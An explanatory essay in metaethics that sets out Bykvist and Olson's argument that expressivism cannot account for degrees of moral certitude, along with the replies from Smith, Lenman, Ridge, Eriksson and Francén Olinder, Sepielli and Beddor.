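# Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson on expressivism and degrees of moral confidence

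## Why are degrees of moral confidence a problem for expressivism?

Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson are Swedish philosophers who work on value theory and metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what moral words mean. In joint papers since 2009, they have argued that expressivism, an influential view of moral judgement, cannot explain the ordinary fact that people are surer of some moral claims than of others.

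Suppose Mary judges that it is wrong to break promises. According to cognitivism, her judgement is a belief, like her belief that the shops close at six. According to non-cognitivism, it is a desire, a plan or some similar attitude, such as disapproval of breaking promises or a desire that people keep them. Most non-cognitivists also adopt expressivism, a theory that explains the meaning of "Breaking promises is wrong" by the attitude the sentence expresses, much as we would explain "Hooray for the fire brigade" by the speaker's enthusiasm.

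In a 2002 paper that he later reprinted as *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004), Michael Smith called evaluative judgement "Janus-faced". Someone who judges an act desirable can be more or less confident of this and have better or worse grounds for it, as with a belief. But the judgement can also motivate the person to act without any further desire, as a desire can. Cognitivists have mostly taken the likeness to belief for granted and worried about how to explain motivation, while non-cognitivists have done the reverse. Smith argued that non-cognitivists, who already knew they had to explain the likeness to belief, cannot account for all of it.

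### Certitude, importance and robustness

Smith distinguished three features of moral judgements. Certitude is how sure someone is of a judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Importance is how much value, or how strong a reason, the judgement ascribes to something. Robustness is how stable the judgement would be under new information and reflection.

Certitude, importance and robustness can vary independently. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, imagine someone with low certitude that an autonomous life has great intrinsic value and high certitude that bodily pleasure has moderate intrinsic value. Or someone may doubt that there is a strong reason to save a stranger's two children at the cost of one's own child, while feeling quite sure that there is a weak reason to satisfy one's whims. They also describe a newspaper reader who has certitude without robustness: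 she is sure of her strong moral opinions on any given day, but they change with what she last read or watched. Robustness and importance are independent too, since a person can believe for a lifetime that jumping a queue is a minor wrong, and for only a week that eating meat is a grave one.

Much everyday uncertainty about right and wrong is uncertainty about facts, as when a voter doubts a tax because its effects are unclear. Non-cognitivists have no special trouble with that. They have trouble with fundamental moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what matters morally that would remain even if someone knew all the non-moral facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, the book that contains the chapter, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly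 what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she must give it away because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

A non-cognitivist could reply that if the theory has no room for moral uncertainty, then there is none, and Alice's state is an illusion. MacAskill and colleagues don't find this credible, and they say the leading non-cognitivists don't either. Many of these are quasi-realists, who want to earn the right to talk of moral truth, belief and confidence as realists do. A quasi-realist who explained moral uncertainty away would be abandoning that project, so it is fair to non-cognitivists to treat moral uncertainty as a fact that any theory has to explain.

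### Smith's argument

Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, gives a clear reconstruction of Smith's reasoning, set out below. The words quoted in step 3 are Smith's own.

1. Moral judgements vary in certitude, importance and robustness, and each of these can change while the other two stay fixed.
2. If non-cognitivists are right, a moral judgement is a desire, so certitude, importance and robustness must all be features of desires.
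3. Desires have "just two structural features" of any use here: their strength, meaning how powerfully they motivate, and the stability of that strength as new information comes in.
4. Stability can serve as robustness.
5. That leaves only strength to serve as both certitude and importance.
6. Strength cannot be both, because certitude and importance vary independently.
7. So non-cognitivists must leave at least one feature of moral judgement unexplained.

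Step 4 is generous to non-cognitivists, because one who cannot explain confidence may be unable to explain robustness either. This follows if robustness is the stability of a person's confidence, as Lenman (2003) describes it in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*. Lenman himself is more hopeful and concludes that anyone who can explain certitude can explain robustness with little further work. The debate has therefore concentrated on certitude and importance.

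The strength of a desire cannot represent both certitude and value by combining them into a single number, because different judgements can produce the same number. In an example from Tresan (2003), *Commentary on Michael Smith's "Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation"*, a certain amount of autonomy is worth 10 if autonomy is good at all and 0 if it isn't, while a certain amount of pleasure is worth 9 either way. Someone who weights value by certitude will choose the autonomy only if 10*p* is greater than 9, where *p* is their certitude that autonomy is good. If *p* is below 0.9, they will choose the pleasure, even though they rate autonomy higher. If the strength of the desire for autonomy represents the product, 10*p*, then a person who is half sure that autonomy is worth 10 has exactly the same desire as a person who is fully sure that it is worth 5, although their judgements differ.

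Non-cognitivists have most often attacked the second step. Ridge points out that it assumes they can appeal only to features of desires, an assumption that hybrid theorists reject because they add a belief to the desire.

The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström raised the problem before Smith, in a 1990 textbook, *Grundbok i värdeteori*. Björkholm (2018) credits Bergström with the objection in broad outline and Smith with the detailed version. Bergström was objecting to emotivism, the simplest kind of non-cognitivism, which holds that valuing something is just liking or disliking it. Liking seems to vary only in strength, and for an emotivist that strength corresponds to how much value a person ascribes to the thing, so nothing is left to correspond to how sure the person is. Bergström already set aside uncertainty that comes from ignorance of the facts. The problem arises when someone is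 unsure which criteria are correct, for instance whether an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right.

### What cognitivists get free

A cognitivist can distinguish importance from certitude. When Mary believes that autonomy has *great* value, importance is part of what she believes, and certitude is her credence, the degree to which she believes it. Either can change without the other, just as someone can be slightly or very confident that a mountain is enormous.

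Cognitivists can explain moral certitude as a degree of belief, but philosophers dispute what degrees of belief are, and some deny that belief comes in degrees at all. Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, concede this and claim only that moral certitude poses no *special* problem for cognitivists, because whatever explains confidence about the weather will also explain confidence about morals. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, accepts that realists have this advantage, provided that credences in ordinary factual claims turn out to be unproblematic.

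### The top and the bottom of the scale

Strength of desire would be an awkward measure of certitude even if it were not needed to measure anything else. Someone fully certain of a claim believes it to degree 1 and its negation to degree 0, but desire has no obvious equivalent of degree 1. Bykvist and Olson observe that however much a person wants something, we can imagine the same person wanting it more, and the increases need not approach a limit. They call the search for a natural maximum the normalization problem.

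A mathematical conversion won't solve the problem. One could convert a strength *s* into *s*/(1+*s*), which approaches 1 as *s* grows but never reaches it. Nobody could then be fully certain of any moral claim, and MacAskill and colleagues count the possibility of full moral certainty among the mundane facts that a theory must respect. The choice of formula would also be arbitrary. A desire of strength 2 becomes a certitude of 2/3 under this formula, but 1/2 under *s*/(2+*s*).

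The bottom of the scale has received less attention, perhaps because of a slip in wording. MacAskill and colleagues describe certitude as running from "complete uncertainty (credence 0)" to complete certainty, and they suggest that complete indifference might be the matching minimum for desire. But credence 0 in a claim means being sure it is false, as they say later in the chapter. Complete uncertainty usually means being torn, with a credence near 0.5, or having no view.

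Indifference looks like a poor choice for the zero point of certitude. Someone who has credence 0 that torture is good will normally loathe torture. If loathing counts as a desire of negative strength, certitude falls below 0, which makes no sense. Someone who has never thought about a practice might also be indifferent to it, but that person is hardly in the same state as someone certain that it has no value. Bykvist and Olson therefore seem to concede too much when they grant that desire has a natural minimum, and the normalization problem arises at the minimum as well as the maximum.

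### Two simple repairs

A non-cognitivist might try to do without a third feature by identifying certitude with robustness: the harder it would be to shift Mary's attitude, the surer she is. The newspaper reader is one counterexample. MacAskill and colleagues have another, which I find cleaner evidence

 because nothing in it depends on how heatedly anyone speaks. Someone starts with very low credence that insects have moral rights, having seen little evidence. More information comes in, and it leaves the credence where it was. The judgement that insects have no rights is now harder to dislodge, so its robustness has grown, while its certitude has stayed the same. If certitude were robustness, that could not happen.

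The other repair still uses strength as the only measure, but applies it to two desires. On what MacAskill and colleagues call the attitudinal ladder, Mary's judgement that she has reason to keep her promises is a desire to desire to keep them. Importance is the strength of the first-order desire to keep her promises, and certitude is the strength of the second-order desire to have that desire. Importance and certitude can then vary independently, as Smith required.

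Smith considered this proposal and thought the assignment arbitrary, since the second-order desire could just as well stand for importance and the first-order desire for certitude. Tresan replies that the assignment has a rationale if there are good reasons to accept non-cognitivism and a higher-order desire is the nearest thing to certitude that a non-cognitivist can find. That is a fair reply, but it makes the proposal only as credible as the independent case for non-cognitivism.

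Smith also objected, in Lenman's summary, that the ladder gets motivation wrong. A first-order desire that Mary merely wants to have does not motivate her, so she would always act on her stronger second-order desire. Great confidence about something minor would then always outweigh slight confidence about something momentous, though on a common-sense view either could outweigh the other. Tresan can avoid this by saying that Mary actually has the first-order desire, along with a second-order desire to act on it, so that both motivate her and their strengths combine.

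Neither amendment supplies a maximum, since a desire to desire has no more of an upper limit than any other desire. Neither amendment distinguishes wanting an attitude because it seems correct from wanting it because having it is beneficial. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil demon who will harm your family unless you desire always to keep your promises, whether or not you actually keep them. You would then have an intense desire to desire to keep your promises, but you might be no more confident than before that you have any reason to keep them. A slightly different demon, who punishes people for failing to act on the desire, raises the same problem for Tresan's version.

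### Danielsson's defence of emotivism

Sven Danielsson (2009) tried to supply that distinction in *Om moraliska övertygelsers styrka* ("On the strength of moral convictions"), published in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, where he defended emotivism in its simple form, without added beliefs. He thought that how sure someone is may mean different things on different occasions: how firmly the person holds an attitude, how firmly they believe they hold it, or what attitude they take to having it. On the last suggestion, the valuation is an ordinary first-order liking and certitude is a further attitude towards it, which removes the appearance of arbitrariness.

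Danielsson used Pascal's wager to deal with attitudes that are advantageous to hold. In the wager, a person doubts that God exists but sees an enormous advantage in believing it. This person likes the belief as a means to happiness but dislikes it as a means to truth. Danielsson proposed that only liking or disliking a belief as a means to truth bears on certitude.

Bykvist and Olson (2010) replied in the same journal with *Om moraliska övertygelsers styrka och emotivismens svaghet* ("On the strength of moral convictions and the weakness of emotivism"). They give two counterexamples to the view that moral confidence is the firmness of an attitude. The moral weathervane is very sure that euthanasia is wrong but would drop the view after a little argument. The dogmatist is not very sure that it is wrong but would be hard to persuade otherwise. A self-aware weathervane may even expect to give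 up the view and still be sure of it. They also object to explaining confidence by attitudes to one's own attitudes, since small children may have none and yet can be more or less sure that something is wrong.

Bykvist and Olson's best point is that, if emotivism is true, it is hard to see how Mary could favour her disapproval of torture as a means to finding the truth. A belief that matches the facts is a way of having found the truth, but for an emotivist, disapproval of torture doesn't represent torture as being any way at all. They consider a substitute goal, suggested by Jens Johansson, of liking what is good. Someone with that goal wants to satisfy the condition "if X is good, I like X", but calling X "good" inside an if-clause doesn't express any liking for X. Emotivists already need to explain such sentences, a difficulty known as the Frege–Geach problem, so Danielsson's filter for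 the demon relies on an account that they have yet to give.

Danielsson also argued, more boldly, that emotivism explains why betting cannot measure confidence in claims about basic values, and that this counts in its favour. A tradition that goes back to Frank Ramsey measures a person's confidence in a claim by what they would bet on it. The prize must be worth having whether or not the claim is true, so a bet for money cannot measure someone's confidence that money has value. It is even harder to find a suitable prize for a bet on the claim that getting what one wants is the only thing with intrinsic value. And if there are no truths about basic values, not even God could say who won. Emotivism explains the failure of the betting test because, on that view, something's being fundamentally good is not a possible state of affairs, so it cannot be the outcome of a lottery.

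Bykvist and Olson grant that the betting test breaks down in such cases but deny that emotivism is the reason, since the test also breaks down for some plain matters of fact. For example, nobody can measure confidence that the institution of money exists by offering 100 kronor if it doesn't. They compare betting to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range of temperatures, and note that even among philosophers in Ramsey's tradition, only a minority identify confidence with a willingness to bet. This undercuts Danielsson's inference. It also means that cognitivists cannot use betting to say what confidence in a basic value consists in, and must rely on the general notion of degree of belief, which is itself disputed.

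## Can a mixture of belief and desire explain moral confidence?

Smith argues that a desire's strength is the only feature that could represent either certitude or importance, and that it cannot represent both. James Lenman and Michael Ridge responded by adding a belief to the desire, since beliefs already seem to come in degrees. Makins (2021) observes in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* that this response accepts Smith's conclusion that desires alone cannot capture moral doubt. Bykvist and Olson argued against such hybrid theories in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude* (2009). MacAskill and colleagues restate their argument in chapter 7 of *Moral Uncertainty*, which draws on that paper.

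Ridge calls the hybrid view ecumenical expressivism. On this view, someone who judges an act right has a general desire for acts with a certain property, which we can describe without moral words, and believes that this act has the property. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, a utilitarian judges that it is right to stick to a vegetarian diet. She approves of acts insofar as they tend to maximize overall happiness, and she believes that sticking to a vegetarian diet tends to do so.

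Because the mixture includes a belief, this view may look like cognitivism. Ridge gave two reasons in 2003 why it isn't. First, a moral judgement doesn't require a belief with any particular content. A utilitarian's belief is about happiness, for example, and a religious person's may be about what God favours. Second, the truth of the belief doesn't settle whether the judgement is true. If you call Jones's honesty desirable because you think God would favour it, Ridge can agree that God would favour it and still deny that this makes it desirable. His denial expresses his own attitudes.

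In the simplest version of the theory, certitude is the strength of the belief and importance is the strength of the general desire, which avoids having to convert degrees of desire into degrees of certainty. The theory also allows for a person who judges that she ought to do something but has no desire to do it, because she can have a general desire without a particular one. For example, a listless person may want to get some work done today without wanting to do any particular piece of work.

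The utilitarian can have two different doubts about her diet. She may doubt that it maximizes happiness, which the simple theory represents as a weaker belief. She may also come to doubt that maximizing happiness matters morally, which would make her less sure that the diet is right even if her belief about its effects did not change. The theory cannot represent this second doubt, so it accounts for her empirical certainty but not her moral certainty.

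### Lenman's improved self

Lenman and Ridge both anticipated this problem and replaced happiness with the approval of an ideal advisor. For Lenman, the advisor is an improved version of oneself. To wonder whether abortion is wrong is to wonder what attitude one would take to it if one were, for example, very clever and fully informed. The description of the advisor has to avoid moral terms, because a belief about what a *morally* better self would want would be a moral belief, and non-cognitivists deny that there are moral beliefs. A speaker who calls this self "improved" expresses a desire to act as that self would want.

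Certitude is then the person's confidence that the improved self would want them to do the act, and importance is how strongly they think that self would want it. For example, Lenman is quite sure that an improved Lenman would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether the improved Lenman thinks he should have married by now. This leaves two actual desires, to do the act and to do whatever the improved self would want, which Lenman uses to measure how much a person cares about acting on their moral judgements. He explains weakness of will by saying that someone may care rather little about acting on them.

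This answers Smith's challenge as Smith posed it, because certitude and importance can now vary independently. It also accounts for fundamental uncertainty better than the simple theory did, because a person who wonders whether happiness is all that matters can wonder whether a cleverer, better-informed self would care about anything else.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that, however we describe the advisor, a person can be certain what the advisor would approve of and still be unsure whether that approval shows anything to be right. Ridge's 2003 paper gives good examples, although he used them against Smith's own analysis of moral terms. One is that full information might make someone jaded and cynical. Another is the Muggletonians, a religious sect who took the story of the tree of knowledge so seriously that they thought reason and knowledge harmful. According to Richard Holton, whose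 work Ridge cites, they would have regarded their fully informed selves as Satan-like.

Lenman thinks confidence in the advisor consists partly in confidence that the advisor would endorse one's following the advice, and partly in confidence that different advisors would agree. For example, a religious believer may defer both to a fully informed self and to a self who conforms completely to God's will, and may be unsure whether the two would give the same advice.

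That accounts for much real moral doubt, but all of it is doubt about what certain imaginary people would think. Self-endorsement is poor evidence of moral authority, because a ruthless advisor would presumably endorse ruthlessness, and a Muggletonian could be certain that the Satan-like self approves of its own advice. Agreement between advisors is better evidence, but someone can be sure that they would agree and still wonder whether they would be right. Lenman's account includes no state of mind that could be this last doubt.

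In 2003, Ridge questioned whether there is any such doubt to explain. Ordinary people understand the question "How confident are you that pleasure is good for its own sake?", and he can answer it using his theory. He was less sure that they understand a question about their confidence in their concept of goodness as what God would command. That question is stilted, but a churchgoer who wonders whether God's commanding something really makes it right is asking much the same thing in plain words, and she is not confused.

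Ridge later raised a different objection to theories like Lenman's, which measure confidence by how well a person expects a judgement to stand up to improvement. He thinks confidence is usually less intellectual, closer to a willingness to rely on the judgement when something is at stake. People who have never thought about improved versions of themselves can still be more or less sure that stealing is wrong.

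### Ridge's two-part formula

By the time he wrote *Ecumenical Expressivism* (2007), Ridge had changed his account to make room for doubt about the advisor. As MacAskill and colleagues quote him, two factors now represent a person's certainty that they should do something:

- (a) their ordinary certainty that the relevant sort of advisor would approve of it
- (b) the relative strength of their desire to do what such an advisor would approve of

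The desire in (b) has to supply the fundamental certitude that Lenman's theory lacked. If you are sure what the advisor would say but only weakly drawn to following the advice, your weak desire is supposed to be your doubt about the advisor's authority.

Ridge made the strength relative to the person's other desires because of what he called motivational maladies, states like depression and listlessness that weaken a person's desires in general. He did not want every depressed person to count as having lost confidence in all their moral judgements.

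He did not say how to combine the two factors. Multiplying them, the obvious suggestion, gives the wrong totals. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that we could rate Mary's desire to follow the advisor at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that she is 80% sure the advisor would approve of eating meat. Her certitude that eating meat is right would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. On the hybrid view, judging that it is not right combines the same desire with the belief that the advisor would not approve. She holds that belief to degree 0.2, so her certitude that eating meat is not right would be 0.1. Her certitudes in a claim and its negation would add up to 0.5, when they should add up to 1.

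Rating the desire on such a scale already assumes a solution to the normalization problem. MacAskill and colleagues connect this problem with another, about what they call cross-attitudinal comparisons. A person can be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. On Ridge's theory, her confidence in the arithmetic is the strength of a belief, while her confidence in utilitarianism comes from a belief and a desire together. To make sense of the belief being stronger than the combination, we seem to need a joint scale for beliefs and desires, and nobody has said how to construct one.

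Even a formula that always gave a number between 0 and 1 would not be enough, because two such numbers can be compared only if they measure the same thing. A school could convert its pupils' heights and maths marks into numbers between 0 and 1, but a pupil with 0.9 for height and 0.7 for maths would not therefore be taller than she is good at maths.

For a cognitivist, moral and non-moral confidence are the same thing, since both kinds of judgement are beliefs. As Björkholm notes in *Moralisk övertygelsegrad och kognitivismens eventuella överlägsenhet* (2018) ("Degree of moral conviction and the possible superiority of cognitivism"), a cognitivist can therefore easily allow that someone is surer that giving to charity is right than that it will rain at midsummer. The comparison problem shows that the 2007 formula needs a common measure for the two kinds of confidence. It doesn't show that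 a hybrid theorist could never find one, and Ridge has since looked for one in betting behaviour.

### Love and depression

MacAskill and colleagues' main objection is a dilemma about the strength of the desire in (b), which must be either relative or absolute. They take relative strength to be the desire's strength divided by a weighted average of the strengths of the person's other desires, by analogy with relative prices.

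An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose your desire to do what your advisor would approve of has strength 6. You have only two other desires, one for ice cream with strength 4 and one for the company of an old friend with strength 2. Weighted equally, these two average 3, so the relative strength of your moral desire is 2. Then you fall in love with the friend, and your desire for the friend's company rises to 8. The average rises to 6, and the relative strength of your moral desire falls to 1.

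| What happens | Moral desire (absolute strength) | Ice cream | Friend | Relative strength of moral desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| You fall in love | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| You go off ice cream | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Depression halves every desire | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Falling in love has halved the relative strength of your moral desire, so the formula implies that you are now less sure of your moral judgements. It also implies that you would become surer of them if you stopped liking ice cream. Love may sometimes make people doubt morality, as MacAskill and colleagues allow, but it surely doesn't have to.

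If Ridge uses absolute strength instead, love and ice cream make no difference. But depression cuts the strength from 6 to 3, and your moral certitude falls with it. Ridge made the strength relative to avoid this result. A depressed person may have little energy for doing what is right but still be as sure as ever about what is right.

Appealing to relative strength does not fully protect Ridge's view from the problem of depression either. Depression leaves the relative strengths of desires unchanged only if it weakens them all in proportion. If it left the desire for ice cream alone and halved the other two, the relative strength of the moral desire would drop from 2 to 1.2.

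### Could a different formula work?

Instead of using relative or absolute strength, Ridge could compare the desire to follow one advisor with only the desires to follow rival advisors. Suppose you want to follow a utilitarian advisor with strength 6 and a Kantian one with strength 2. The utilitarian's share is 6/8, or 0.75. Falling in love doesn't change this share, because love is not a desire to follow an advisor. A depression that halves both desires doesn't change it either. The share also has a natural maximum of 1, which it reaches when there is no rival.

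So this formula escapes the dilemma as MacAskill and colleagues state it, but it has other faults. It implies that someone who has only ever thought of one advisor is fully certain of that advisor's authority, however weak their desire to follow the advice. It also leaves the comparison with 2 + 2 = 4 unexplained, since a share of desire is still not a degree of belief.

Ridge added a more damaging case in 2018. He imagines meeting the ideal advisor and being so enthralled by the advisor's magnificent appearance that his desire to follow the advice becomes much stronger. On his old theory, he would suddenly be surer of all his moral judgements, which he calls absurd. The case counts against the theory whether it uses absolute strength, relative strength or shares, because the desire that changes is the one that is supposed to account for moral confidence.

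It also suggests why no other function of this belief and this desire is likely to do better. If changes in the desire never affect certitude, the desire plays no role and we return to Lenman's account. If they sometimes do, we can ask whether something irrelevant, like the advisor's looks, could change the desire and thereby change certitude. A defender could insist that the desire is a special one that grows only when a person becomes surer of the advisor's authority. But then we need to know what being surer consists in, which was the original question.

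Ridge no longer defends the formula. In 2018, he called Bykvist and Olson's objections powerful and described the result about falling in love as "insane". He says his difficulty in solving these problems led him to look for a new approach.

### Moral doubt as doubt about classification

The Gothenburg philosophers John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder returned to the idea that certitude belongs to a belief and tried to show that such a belief could involve fundamental doubt after all. In *Non-Cognitivism and the Classification Account of Moral Uncertainty* (2016), they argue that fundamental moral uncertainty resembles a kind of uncertainty we have about ordinary objects. They illustrate this with chairs in *Platitudes and Opacity* (2024). A blindfolded person may be unsure whether she is sitting on a chair because she can't tell whether it has a back. Her uncertainty is derivative because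 it comes from uncertainty about the object's other properties. But someone who can see that an object has four legs, a seat and a back ten centimetres high may still not know whether to call it a chair or a stool. This uncertainty about how to classify the object is fundamental.

In the moral case, each person has a standard that sorts acts by their non-moral properties and so regulates which acts they approve of. The standard is a pattern in their dispositions, and they may be unable to describe it. A woman may approve of acts when and only when she takes them to maximize well-being, without realizing it. Her certitude that an act is right is her degree of confidence in the belief that regulates her approval of it.

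She can then be fundamentally uncertain because her standard gives no clear verdict on some acts, perhaps white lies, or because she does not know her standard well enough to be sure that it condemns every killing of an innocent person. Besides this classification account, Eriksson and Francén Olinder offer a projectivist account for people who know their standard and find it perfectly clear. Projectivists think we tend to experience our own attitudes as if they were features of the world. This tendency can make a person feel that her standard might not match what is *really* right.

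Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, reply that the classification account has the same problem as its predecessors, and that the projectivist account has unacceptable implications. If the woman's standard is utilitarian, the belief that regulates her approval is about whether the act maximizes well-being. But she can be certain that it does and still doubt that it is right, so her doubt, they say, is not about well-being.

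Eriksson and Francén answer that this overlooks how little we know about the contents of our own concepts. Suppose that being a chair just is having certain properties. Someone who has never worked out which properties these are can be certain that an object has all of them but unsure whether it is a chair, even though the two beliefs have the same content. Similarly, the woman can be certain that the act maximizes well-being but less confident in the belief that regulates her approval, because she doesn't recognize it as a belief about well-being.

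This answer works well for people who don't know their own standards, but it doesn't explain the doubt of a utilitarian philosopher who knows exactly what she approves of and why, and still worries about whether happiness is really what matters. Eriksson and Francén have to explain her doubt with the projectivist account, which makes it depend on a mistake. Ridge objects to this, and also to treating her doubt as a second-order thought about her own judgement. It also seems to follow that she ought to stop worrying if she became convinced that moral judgements don't represent anything, which expressivists don't usually claim.

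Ridge has a separate objection to explaining moral doubt by unclear standards. Following the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, he points out that being torn over a borderline case is not the same as being uncertain. Sally may waver over whether to call Tom bald when he has lost some of his hair, but she doesn't think she is missing a fact about his baldness or that further investigation might settle the question. Nor do people agonize over whether Tom is bald, as they do over whether to tell a friend about a spouse's infidelity.

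Eriksson and Francén reply that Sally *knows* she is facing a borderline case, while we often don't know when we are. We expect every object either to be a chair or not, and every act either to be wrong or not, so when our standard doesn't settle a case, we assume there is an answer we don't know. This explains how an unclear standard could feel like uncertainty. But suppose someone agonizing over a white lie learns that her own standard doesn't settle whether it is wrong. She could accept this and still wonder whether she ought to tell the truth, whereas Sally would be untroubled by the equivalent news about "bald".

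## Can degrees of "being for" do the work of degrees of belief?

Lenman, Ridge, and Eriksson and Francén Olinder all explain moral certitude at least partly by a belief. In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (2012), Andrew Sepielli tries to explain it without one. He argues that a desire-like attitude can account for both certitude and importance if it has enough structure, and he takes that structure from Mark Schroeder's solution to a problem about the word "not".

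### The negation problem

The negation problem is the simplest part of the Frege–Geach problem, the difficulty of explaining what moral words mean inside complex sentences. "Not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong", and each gives a different description of Jon. But if thinking murder wrong is just disapproving of it, the sentence becomes "Jon disapproves of murdering", which has only two places for "not".

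| What Jon thinks | As disapproval | As being for |
|---|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong | He disapproves of murdering | He is for blaming for murdering |
| Jon does not think that murdering is wrong | He does not disapprove of murdering | He is not for blaming for murdering |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | He disapproves of not murdering | He is for blaming for not murdering |
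| Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong | ? | He is for not blaming for murdering |

Expressivists could fill the gap by saying that Jon tolerates murder, but they would then have to explain why tolerating murder is inconsistent with disapproving of it. Believing that it is raining is inconsistent with believing that it isn't because the two claims can't both be true. Disapproval and toleration of murder are about the same thing, so the inconsistency would have to come from the attitudes themselves. Schroeder thinks it unclear whether any such inconsistency exists, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Being For*.

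Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, argues that expressivists need more structure. On his proposal, all moral judgements involve a single attitude, being for, which is directed at a further attitude such as blame. To think murder wrong is to be for blaming for murder, and to think it not wrong is to be for *not* blaming for it. Blaming and not blaming are inconsistent, so the conflict now lies in what Jon is for. Schroeder has to assume that being for inconsistent things is inconsistent, as is true of belief and intention but not of desire. You can want both to go to a party and to stay at home, but you can't coherently plan to do both.

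Schroeder developed this theory to see how far expressivism could go, and Schroeder, in *Being for*, concludes that expressivism is coherent but false.

### Sepielli's proposal

Sepielli identifies certitude with the degree to which a person is for blaming, and importance with the degree of blame. If someone is very sure that not paying taxes is a minor wrong, they are strongly for weakly blaming people for it. If they only suspect that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong, they are weakly for strongly blaming people for it.

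Sepielli's proposal answers Smith's argument that desires have too few features. It makes importance part of what Mary is *for*, just as cognitivists make it part of what she believes, so certitude and importance can vary independently.

The attitudinal ladder also used two levels, and Smith called it arbitrary. Sepielli has a better defence against that charge, because expressivists need the two levels to explain negation. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists* (2020), adds that the two levels help explain what makes an attitude a moral one. You can want a cookie and not think it wrong to go without one, because you don't approve of anyone blaming you for it.

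Sepielli also makes the bolder claim that any non-cognitivist theory with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem, and some related problems about probabilistic consistency, can meet Smith's challenge. Theories without that chance are implausible anyway, so Smith's argument would give no further reason to reject non-cognitivism.

This claim is easiest to defend if expressivists can explain negation only by adding structure like Schroeder's. Neil Sinclair rejects Schroeder's argument that this is their only option, and defends two other accounts of negation. If either works, Sepielli must show separately that it leaves room for two kinds of degree. Even if his claim is true, it may not help expressivists much. Schroeder thinks that no theory with the advantages of his own can handle tense, words like "might", or quantifiers like "most". If he is right, and no other kind of theory does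 better, expressivism is implausible even if Sepielli solves the problem of degrees.

### Do plans come in degrees?

In their 2012 paper, Bykvist and Olson reply that Sepielli's account inherits several problems from earlier accounts. They first ask whether being for comes in degrees. Desires do, but it is less clear that plans and intentions do, and expressivists such as Allan Gibbard identify moral judgements with plans. One plan may be more likely than another to survive a change in the planner's beliefs, but that is a difference in robustness, not in degrees of planning. Sepielli needs an argument that being for comes in degrees, and Bykvist and Olson find none in his paper.

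In *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, Goldstein (2016) describes Susan, who wants to visit 20 cathedrals in Europe but can afford tickets for only 19. She plans each visit in detail, quite sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of at least one. So she intends each visit and also intends to skip at least one. This seems reasonable, even though she can't carry out all these intentions together. Goldstein uses degrees of intention to explain why. If, to invent a number, Susan intends each visit to degree 0.95 and the visits are independent, she intends all 20 together only to degree 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

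Goldstein explains these degrees in terms of dispositions. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone who intends to do something is disposed to do it, to look for means of doing it, and not to reconsider. Dispositions can be stronger or weaker. For example, one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of the relevant cases. Goldstein takes the degree of an intention to be a weighted sum of the strengths of these three dispositions, and holds that a rational person's degrees of intention obey the laws of probability.

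Beddor uses this theory to explain remarks like "I believe eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken". The quasi-realist Simon Blackburn took such remarks to express doubt about whether one's belief would survive improvements in information, imagination and so on. But Ava, in Beddor's example, can coherently think her belief might be mistaken even if it survived all of these. Beddor proposes that "might" expresses her credence that eating meat is not wrong. To explain this credence without appealing to moral beliefs, Beddor keeps Sepielli's two levels but replaces "being for" with planning. Ava's certitude that eating meat is wrong is then the degree to which she plans to respond to eating meat with blame, resentment and the like.

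Beddor offers two accounts of what it is to plan to degree 0.8. On the first, which is Goldstein's, Ava manifests the dispositions that make up the plan in 80% of the relevant cases. On the second, plans are a special kind of belief, so Ava has credence 0.8 that she will blame meat eaters, and this credence guides what she does. The last condition matters because a student can believe an oracle's prediction that she will fail an exam without planning to fail it.

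There is now a respectable case that plans come in degrees, but these degrees don't always match a person's certitude. Suppose Ava is 80% sure that eating meat is wrong, but thinks it unfair to blame anyone for an act unless she is nearly certain that it is wrong. She might not blame meat eaters in any of the relevant cases, and she might know this. Both accounts would then put her certitude far below 80%.

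Beddor considers the opposite case, in which someone fully plans to blame meat eaters but isn't sure that eating meat is wrong. Beddor doubts that this is coherent, since any reason to be less than certain is also a reason not to blame. Beddor adds that every expressivist theory would face a similar problem. The first reply makes Ava's caution look more reasonable, and the second leaves the problem unsolved.

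### Listlessness and the utilitarian who won't blame

If a person becomes listless, she will probably be less for praising charity work than she used to be. Sepielli's account then implies that she has become less sure that charity work is right. Bykvist and Olson think he does worse here than Lenman or Ridge, who both tried to keep such motivational problems from affecting certitude.

An expressivist might answer that "being for" is more like a plan than a desire, and that plans survive low moods better. A listless person may still plan to see the dentist on Friday. But on Goldstein's theory, a plan consists partly of tendencies to act and to look for means, and listlessness can weaken both. So although the theory shows how plans could come in degrees, it makes it harder to explain why moral certitude survives listlessness.

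Blame also has good and bad effects that have nothing to do with whether an act is wrong. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but not be for blaming people for it, because she thinks that blame does more harm than good. Conversely, the evil demon's threats could make you be for praising male circumcision without making you any surer that it is right.

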